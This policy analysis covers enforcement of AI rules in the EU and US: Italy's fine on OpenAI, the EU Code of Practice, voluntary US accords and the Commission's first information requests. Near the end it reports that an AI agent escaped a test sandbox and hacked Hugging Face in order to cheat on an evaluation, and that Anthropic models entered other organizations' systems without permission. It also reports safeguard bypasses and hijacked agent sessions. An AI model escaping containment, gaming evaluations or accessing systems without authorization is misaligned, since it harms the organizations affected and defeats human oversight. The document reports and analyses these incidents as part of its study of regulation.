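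### Italy's case against OpenAI

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority and any national regulator could act against it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 20 March 2023 a fault exposed some users' data, and on 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about a month later, after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

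The fine came much later and had less effect. The civil court in Rome recounts the events in its judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR. On 15 February the Irish authority recognized OpenAI's new subsidiary in Dublin as its EU establishment. The Garante continued anyway, and on 2 November 2024 it imposed a €15 million fine and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had started training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had no adequate age checks.

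The Garante had sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished before February 2024. OpenAI argued that Ireland should have received everything, and on 18 March 2026 the court agreed and annulled the whole decision. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company gains an EU establishment before a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that an authority's power to hear a case shouldn't depend on first deciding what kind of breach occurred.

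The court annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the accusations. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). As of early December, there is no public report of an appeal or an Irish decision.

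*Establish, Then Escape* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) argues that the ruling could leave no one able to punish OpenAI's conduct at launch. Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's establishment there, and OpenAI had no such establishment at the time. The paper applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. If DeepSeek gained a recognized EU establishment a month before the first fine, all those cases would collapse, and the new lead authority might have no power over the earlier conduct.

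Their worry is reasonable but may be too pessimistic. Under the 2019 opinion, the lead authority would continue the pending case, which would make little sense if it could not judge what the company had already done. But the opinion is not binding, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point. Until it does, a company under investigation has a strong reason to seek recognition before the decision. OpenAI probably did not set up its Irish subsidiary for this reason, since it did so six days before Italy's first order.

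The ruling left intact the GDPR's emergency power, which lets a national authority impose measures in its own territory for up to three months if it must act urgently to protect people's rights. Companies without an EU establishment cannot rely on the one-stop system. In early 2025 the Garante restricted DeepSeek's use of Italians' data after the app had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026).

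### National authorities that are still missing

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their AI Act authorities. *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), an article on the Russian regional site 72news.ru, relays a count Politico published in November 2026, which found that sixteen countries missed the deadline. Six of them, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia, had still not chosen an authority, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start legal proceedings against the countries responsible.

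The other eleven countries met the deadline. A named authority may still lack engineers who can examine an AI system, and no EU-wide count of national staff seems to be public. Delay also affects ordinary people. In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not named its supervisor and that Danes had no national route for complaints.

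These gaps will matter less to frontier developers than to their customers, because the AI Office already supervises the developers' models and most of the products they build themselves. If the supermarket chain in the example were Austrian, it would have no AI regulator. That will become more important in December 2027, when the duties on high-risk systems begin.

### Central expertise or national speed

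The case for central supervision is strongest for the models themselves. Few people can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and the answer is the same in every country. The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Dividing them among the member states would leave about one person per country. Developers also benefit from dealing with a single authority and a single interpretation of the rules.

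The Irish delays are weaker evidence against this arrangement than they seem. Under the GDPR, the country a company picks as its base leads enforcement. The AI Act gives that role to Brussels wherever the company is based, so a developer cannot move to a friendlier supervisor, and the AI Office can decide without other regulators' agreement. However, the GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent of government, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and may therefore have reasons to treat an American company leniently.

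Centralization also means that if the AI Office is slow or mistaken, no one else can enforce the same duty. Italy restricted ChatGPT ten days after the data breach. Under Article 75, a national authority worried about a developer's own chatbot could wait four months to learn whether the AI Office will act. The article contains no emergency power like the GDPR's. A data protection authority could still step in, but only if the problem involved personal data.

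Competition law offers another example of a national authority acting faster than the Commission. In July 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case, discussed in Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access and the DMA's Centralised Enforcement*, over how Meta had built its AI assistant into WhatsApp. The Commission opened its own investigation into AI on WhatsApp about five months later. By the end of 2025, Italy had ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut out rival chatbots.

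Fast national action also has drawbacks. Italians lost ChatGPT for about a month, and if a dozen countries had each set different conditions for its return, OpenAI might have withdrawn from some of them or built several versions. The GDPR's three-month limit on urgent national measures offers a workable compromise. The EU could let a national authority restrict a dangerous AI product on its own territory for a short time, and then let the AI Office extend the order to the whole Union or lift it.

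Such a power would help most with harms to a product's own users, such as when a chatbot encourages teenagers to hurt themselves. It would do little to reduce catastrophic risk. If Italy blocked a model that could help someone make a pathogen, a person in another country could still use it, and the disease could spread to Italy. The EU depends on the AI Office to act quickly against that kind of danger.

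## Standards negotiated between regulators and developers

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Because developers have most of the technical knowledge, regulators often work out these details with them.

Models also change faster than statutes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Any detailed tests in it would have been out of date before the Act took effect. A code or an agreement is easier to revise, but a developer who helps to write a rule has an interest in keeping it cheap to follow.

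### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out a well-known theory of when such bargaining works. They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion, because many companies will comply if someone explains the problem and asks. Punishing every slip teaches companies to hide information and argue over the letter of the rules. If a company refuses or cheats, the regulator should escalate to a warning, then a fine, then criminal charges, and finally revoking its license. Once the company cooperates again, the regulator should return to persuasion.

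Persuasion depends on the company believing the sanctions are real. Suppose an extra round of safety tests costs $20 million. A conscientious developer will run it when asked, but one that cares only about money will compare the cost with the risk of punishment. If the regulator catches one skipped round in four, the fine has to exceed $80 million to change that developer's mind. Without such a fine, running the tests leaves the conscientious developer $20 million worse off than its rival.

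The regulator must also be able to tell cooperation from cheating, which is hard in AI. A factory inspector can see whether a machine has a guard, but an official who reads that a model failed to design a pathogen can't easily tell whether the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them and the state punishes breaches. California's SB 53 comes close to this, although no official has to approve a developer's safety framework first.

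### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The AI Act required the AI Office to have a code ready by May 2025. If the code was still unfinished in August, or the office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. Developers therefore knew that if the talks failed, the Commission might impose rules they had no part in writing.

Independent experts drafted the text. The chairs for the Safety and Security chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants commented through working groups. They included developers, companies that build on their models, academics and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and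 the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommended the code of practice to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Her remark raises the question of how far industry shaped the text.

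### What the safety chapter requires

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarizes the chapter's ten commitments measure by measure. For example, a signatory preparing a model that might help someone make a pathogen needs a framework that explains when it will test for this danger, who is responsible and what it will do at each level of risk. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

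The framework must divide the risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the company's models have not reached. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. This should stop it from discovering a danger before deciding what to do about it.

The company then works out how an attack might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must leave a safety margin for what the tests might have missed, such as abilities that appear only after release or users who get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, then reassess the risk. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with its evidence. After release, it must monitor the model, give outside evaluators free access, and report serious incidents, within two days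 if they affect critical infrastructure.

The Code is weakest in letting each signatory decide what risk is acceptable. Signatories must justify their criteria, but the Code sets no common limit, such as a maximum score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Two companies could test similar models, make opposite decisions and both claim to follow the Code.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions or answer for them. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices that would not dictate which ones to make. Her criticism is slightly too strong for signatories, who must explain their risk criteria to the AI Office. But the public gets at most a summary, so outside experts can't easily challenge the reasoning.

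### What signing changes

A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will then focus on whether the company follows the Code. *AI Act*, by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, describes this benefit as a presumption of compliance, but the Act reserves that presumption for formal European standards. The Code serves as a substitute until those standards take effect.

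Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Office promised to treat companies as acting in good faith even if they could not carry out every commitment immediately. Signatories can withdraw at any time but must still obey the Act.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral have signed the whole Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had shrunk to 21 full signatories, still including all six. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

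Meta, which refused to sign the Code, must report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the Code's. Meta may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, must prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

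The Code affects how Meta complies even though Meta rejected it. If Meta gave no outside evaluators access to a risky model, for example, it would probably have to explain what it did instead. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is an exaggeration, because a company that refuses can still sell its models in Europe, but the extra paperwork does press it to sign.

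### Agreements with less behind them

American and British officials also negotiate with developers, but no frontier safety statute stands behind their agreements.

| Arrangement | Parties | What developers agree to | If a developer breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office; 21 full signatories, plus xAI for safety | Testing, safeguards, reports to the AI Office, incident reporting | It loses the easier way to show compliance; the Act's duties and fines remain |
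| CAISI testing agreements | CAISI and individual developers, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research | No legal penalty |
| UK testing | AI Security Institute and individual developers | Access to models, on terms they negotiate | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord | President Trump; Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | No penalty in the accord |

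In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025. The government tests their models and tells the companies what it finds, but it cannot make them follow its advice or delay a release.

The tests have still led to changes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers could take control of the agent's session about half the time by combining the flaws with another attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But any company would want to fix a flaw that could drive away customers, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if CAISI's advice meant canceling a launch.

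In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm thinks he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It depends on developers' consent because Britain has no statute on frontier AI. In August 2025 *Time* reported that Google had given the institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise to be open about safety testing, which it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before, but the company faced no penalty.

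### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document, on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legal duties. The companies promise to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord also says that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later (both quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

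The companies in the accord will meet regularly to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord itself sets no common test and that the government doesn't appoint the auditor. The companies therefore also choose who checks their compliance.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. After its first meeting, Clayton said it had set out a "protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

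Officials and the signatories agreed on some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they decide what the auditors should check. Still, anyone can check whether a company has met a deadline more easily than whether it has kept a general promise to be careful.

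A company that breaks its promises under the accord could face legal consequences, even though the accord itself provides none. The FTC can treat a false public promise as deception, and it has punished companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary program for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the new task force, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The FTC could easily act against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but proving that a company's internal controls were not "robust" would be much harder.

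### Do companies keep their promises?

The accord resembles the eight commitments that the Biden White House persuaded 15 companies to make in 2023, on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well all 16 companies had kept the commitments by the end of 2024.

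The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's published documents for evidence. Two team members answered every question separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, and Apple only 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and they did so through their testing agreements.

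A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Most of them did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. High scores are also hard to interpret because the study has no comparison group of companies that made no commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better. If so, those companies may have promised mostly what they were already doing.

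The study also found that the commitments were often too vague to judge and that nobody had to check whether companies kept them. The 2026 accord's auditors and board committees could do some of that checking, but a promise of "robust" controls is still vague.

There is less evidence on the EU Code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that the Code's signatories averaged 11.2 points more than non-signatories. It did not attribute the difference to the Code, which was published midway through the research and was not yet enforceable with penalties. It also reported that Google had added harmful manipulation, a risk the Code lists, to its safety framework. This is weak evidence that the Code influenced Google, but it concerns the content of a safety policy, which transparency scores mostly don't measure.

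*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of AI models for government use, later compared 39 models and found almost no difference between the documentation for signatories' models, which scored 27.6 on average, and for the others, which scored 26.3. Signatories explained the use of their models better but disclosed less about training data and computing power. This may be because more non-signatories publish their model weights, which requires them to document more. Neither study tested whether signatories run better safety tests or hold back dangerous models, so the Code's effect on safety remains largely unknown.

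### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development of a model if it could not make the model adequately safe. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

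Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has become dangerous, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise to pause is most useful when competition is fierce, which is when the new policy lets the company continue. Customers and governments that relied on the old pledge had no say in the change.

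In Europe, Anthropic has made a similar commitment that is harder to abandon. As a signatory of the Code, it has agreed to proceed with development and release only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It could withdraw its signature, but it would still have to reduce those risks under the AI Act, and the Commission could still fine it. However, Anthropic chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it might try to include its competitors' behavior among them.

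Some safety frameworks contain "marginal risk" clauses, under which a developer counts only the danger its model adds to that of models already available. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that they could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Without that limit, each company could use another's careless release to justify its own.

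### Do negotiated standards only record existing practice?

A common objection to negotiated standards is that companies accept only what they already do. Evidence beyond the 2023 commitments supports this. The major developers had safety frameworks before California or the EU required them, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that legislation now draws on such frameworks. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained how its practices matched the Code shortly before EU enforcement began. OpenAI may therefore not have had to change much.

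Writing down existing practice can still change what the least careful companies do. If four developers test their models for help with biological weapons and a fifth doesn't, a rule requiring the test affects only the fifth. That company may be the one most likely to cause a disaster, and the rule also removes its cost advantage over the others. A standard also helps newcomers see what regulators expect. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for developers from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code.

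This reply works only if the standard applies to companies that don't want it. The White House Accord binds nobody, while the Code is backed by a statute that applies to Meta and DeepSeek whether or not they sign the Code.

Regulators can also tighten a standard after companies have accepted it. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories agreed that adequate safety measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If Google develops a much better test for models that evade human control, other signatories may have to adopt something as good. But if the leading companies all become less careful, they could argue that the state of the art has fallen too.

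The AI Office can also make vague commitments more specific. The Code requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies should divide responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking those risks, and provides a detailed checklist. The checklist isn't binding, but a company that ignores it should expect to be asked why.

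The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, but a new version applies to current signatories only if they sign it. A developer that finds the new text too demanding can refuse and prove its compliance another way. The office can therefore raise the standard only as far as companies still prefer signing to that alternative, though it can make the alternative less attractive by examining non-signatories closely.

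The EU also needs to check what signatories to the Code tell it. In November 2026, three civil society groups warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify how much computing power a developer used and whether its test results are accurate. Otherwise, a developer could promise more in each new version of the Code but change little in practice.

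## Investigations, orders and fines

The European Commission's new powers over providers of general-purpose AI models range from requesting documents to removing a model from the European market. By early December, it had publicly used only its power to request documents. In the United States, state penalties are tiny relative to a frontier developer's revenue, but the federal government used export controls to force a frontier model offline in June.

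### The Commission's powers, from letter to recall

The table follows the AI Act and the rules of procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

| Power | When the Commission can use it | How a provider can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Ask for a longer deadline, with reasons |
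| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information falls short, or the model may pose a systemic risk in the EU | Challenge an outside expert's independence; argue over technical access |
| Demand measures, up to withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Measures are necessary and appropriate; before demanding new safeguards against a systemic risk, it must have evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern | Offer commitments instead |
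| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act or refused one of the demands above | Reply to the findings, ask to see the file, then sue |

The Commission can send a request for information without suspecting a breach. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write.

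An evaluation is much more intrusive. Under the procedural regulation, the Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers did. Without that power, a provider could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them.

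The Commission may hire outside experts to run the evaluation, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in the past 12 months. This rule protects the evaluation's independence but makes experts harder to find. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and that developers are most likely to hire those same people.

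Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures from a provider, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The measures listed in the European Commission's *Article 93* include restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model. The provider can instead offer commitments, for example to add a safeguard by a certain date. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and end the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct.

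The procedural regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, which is the closest thing the EU has to an emergency power over frontier models. If a model creates an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the market.

A provider could challenge that power in court. The Act authorized the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for its proceedings, and an order that blocks a model before any proceedings begin arguably goes beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only sets out how to do this in an emergency.

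The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory face a fine of 30% of its turnover.

### How long a provider can hold out

A provider that wants more time has to ask before the deadline passes, and the Commission will consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. Once the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to respond, and the response must not exceed 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can ignore late submissions.

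The provider can also ask to see the evidence. This takes time because other companies may have supplied some of it and may want to keep their secrets. The Commission can speed this up by showing the full documents only to outside lawyers and technical experts, who must not pass them on to the provider.

Waiting for the time limit to expire is a poor strategy. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but every request for information or model access restarts the five years. The absolute limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court.

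The Commission may be the slowest part of the process. Christoph treats its enforcement of the Digital Services Act as the closest precedent. That enforcement began quickly, with a formal case against X in December 2023, but the Commission took two years to fine X €120 million, and a frontier developer could release several new models in that time.

A provider then has about two months to sue in the EU's General Court, and can appeal its ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over rebates to computer makers. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in 2024. By then the Commission had imposed a smaller fine for part of the same conduct.

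Challenging a Commission decision in court doesn't automatically suspend it. A developer can contest a fine for fifteen years, as Intel did, but if the Commission orders it to withdraw a model, it must stop selling the model during the case unless a judge suspends the order.

Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to meet the GPAI duties for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

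### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The 29th was a Saturday, and the later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Henna Virkkunen published that weekend.

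Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer. According to Mondaq, the AI Act makes the same distinction for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. But Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction and states that the provider "shall supply" the information. Mondaq puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request at the full 3% or €15 million, so a provider would be unwise to treat the title as permission not to answer.

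In some of the requests, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. It hasn't named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks.

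The duty to publish that summary had applied for more than a year, at least to newer models, and it is one of the easiest in the Act to meet. More than 30 companies still had no summary, which suggests that many providers will wait for a regulator to ask. The requests could change this with little effort, because anyone can see whether a company has published its summary.

The requests about security followed a series of accidents over the summer. In mid-July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Stan reports that it did so to cheat on the evaluation it was taking.

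At the end of July, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organizations without permission during tests, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both told the European Commission before they told the public. An official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

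In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. The August requests covered the same subjects, so Virkkunen may have been describing those rather than new ones.

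In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions are better than a general request for documents because the answers should show whether the companies changed anything after the incidents.

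RFIs are legally a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), though some press reports call them an investigation. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have opened proceedings towards a fine, announced an evaluation or restricted a model under the AI Act. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November also asked them to make sure the Commission follows up with evaluations and then, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

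In a notice about its new powers, the European Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if talks are not enough. This follows Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to start with persuasion, but developers have not yet seen the Commission escalate.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could object that the incidents fall outside the AI Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover a model still in testing. A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

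If the official is right, the Act would impose no obligations on a developer with careless test security until a model escaped, even though good security is meant to prevent escapes. The threat of punishment afterwards would still give the developer a reason to take care, much as liability for crashes gives drivers a reason to service their brakes. But the AI Office would have trouble demanding better security from a company whose models hadn't escaped.

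The Commission has an easier case if the model was already on sale. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, which Stan calls the company's flagship. If OpenAI was selling Sol in Europe at the time, it already had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, including the risk that people lose control of it. OpenAI might reply that the test used a different version or configuration. The dispute would then be about whether a modified copy of a released model is the same model, which the EU courts have not decided.

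By signing the Code of Practice, both companies also agreed to manage risks during development as well as after release. Breaking the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act. But a signatory that argued it had no duty to take care during testing would contradict its own commitments, and would find it harder to rely on the Code as proof of compliance elsewhere.

### Who does the checking

If all 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit worked only on the August requests on training data, each would handle about one company, and nobody would be left to test models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI providers by 2030.

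Outsiders can make up for some of the shortage. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file a formal complaint against its provider. These companies often know a good deal about how the model behaves, and a whistleblower may know about a skipped test that no document mentions. But the office's staff still have to work out whether each complaint is true.

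The office also gets advice from its scientific panel. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen called the panel to a meeting on 9 October and spoke of agents escaping control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organizations that test models. The panel can raise a formal alert about a model, which gives the office grounds to evaluate it even if the provider has answered every question.

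### Penalties in the United States

California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the developer's own safety framework, and making a false statement about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had limits of $10 million and $30 million, but the final agreement with the governor reduced them. The Illinois attorney general will also be able to sue for civil penalties under SB 315.

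California's attorney general does not appear to have sued any developer under SB 53. But in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, publicly accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

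Whoever was right, the dispute shows a problem with fining companies for breaking their own frameworks. The company writes the framework, so it can word its promises loosely or say later that they meant something narrower. SB 53 gives developers some reason to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. An official with the power to reject unclear frameworks would fix this, but California has no such official.

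At the federal level, Reuters reported on 30 September that a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC can force companies to hand over documents and testimony. It can act against deception and against unfair practices that cause serious harm people couldn't reasonably avoid. Both powers are harder to apply to a dangerous model that has hurt nobody.

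The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It typically obtains an order telling the company what to do, and the company faces heavy penalties if it breaks that order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. An FTC order that required a developer to keep its safety promises could therefore deter more than any of the state laws, but only after the developer had broken a promise.

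### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

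The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after weeks of talks and after Anthropic had added protections against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users the next day.

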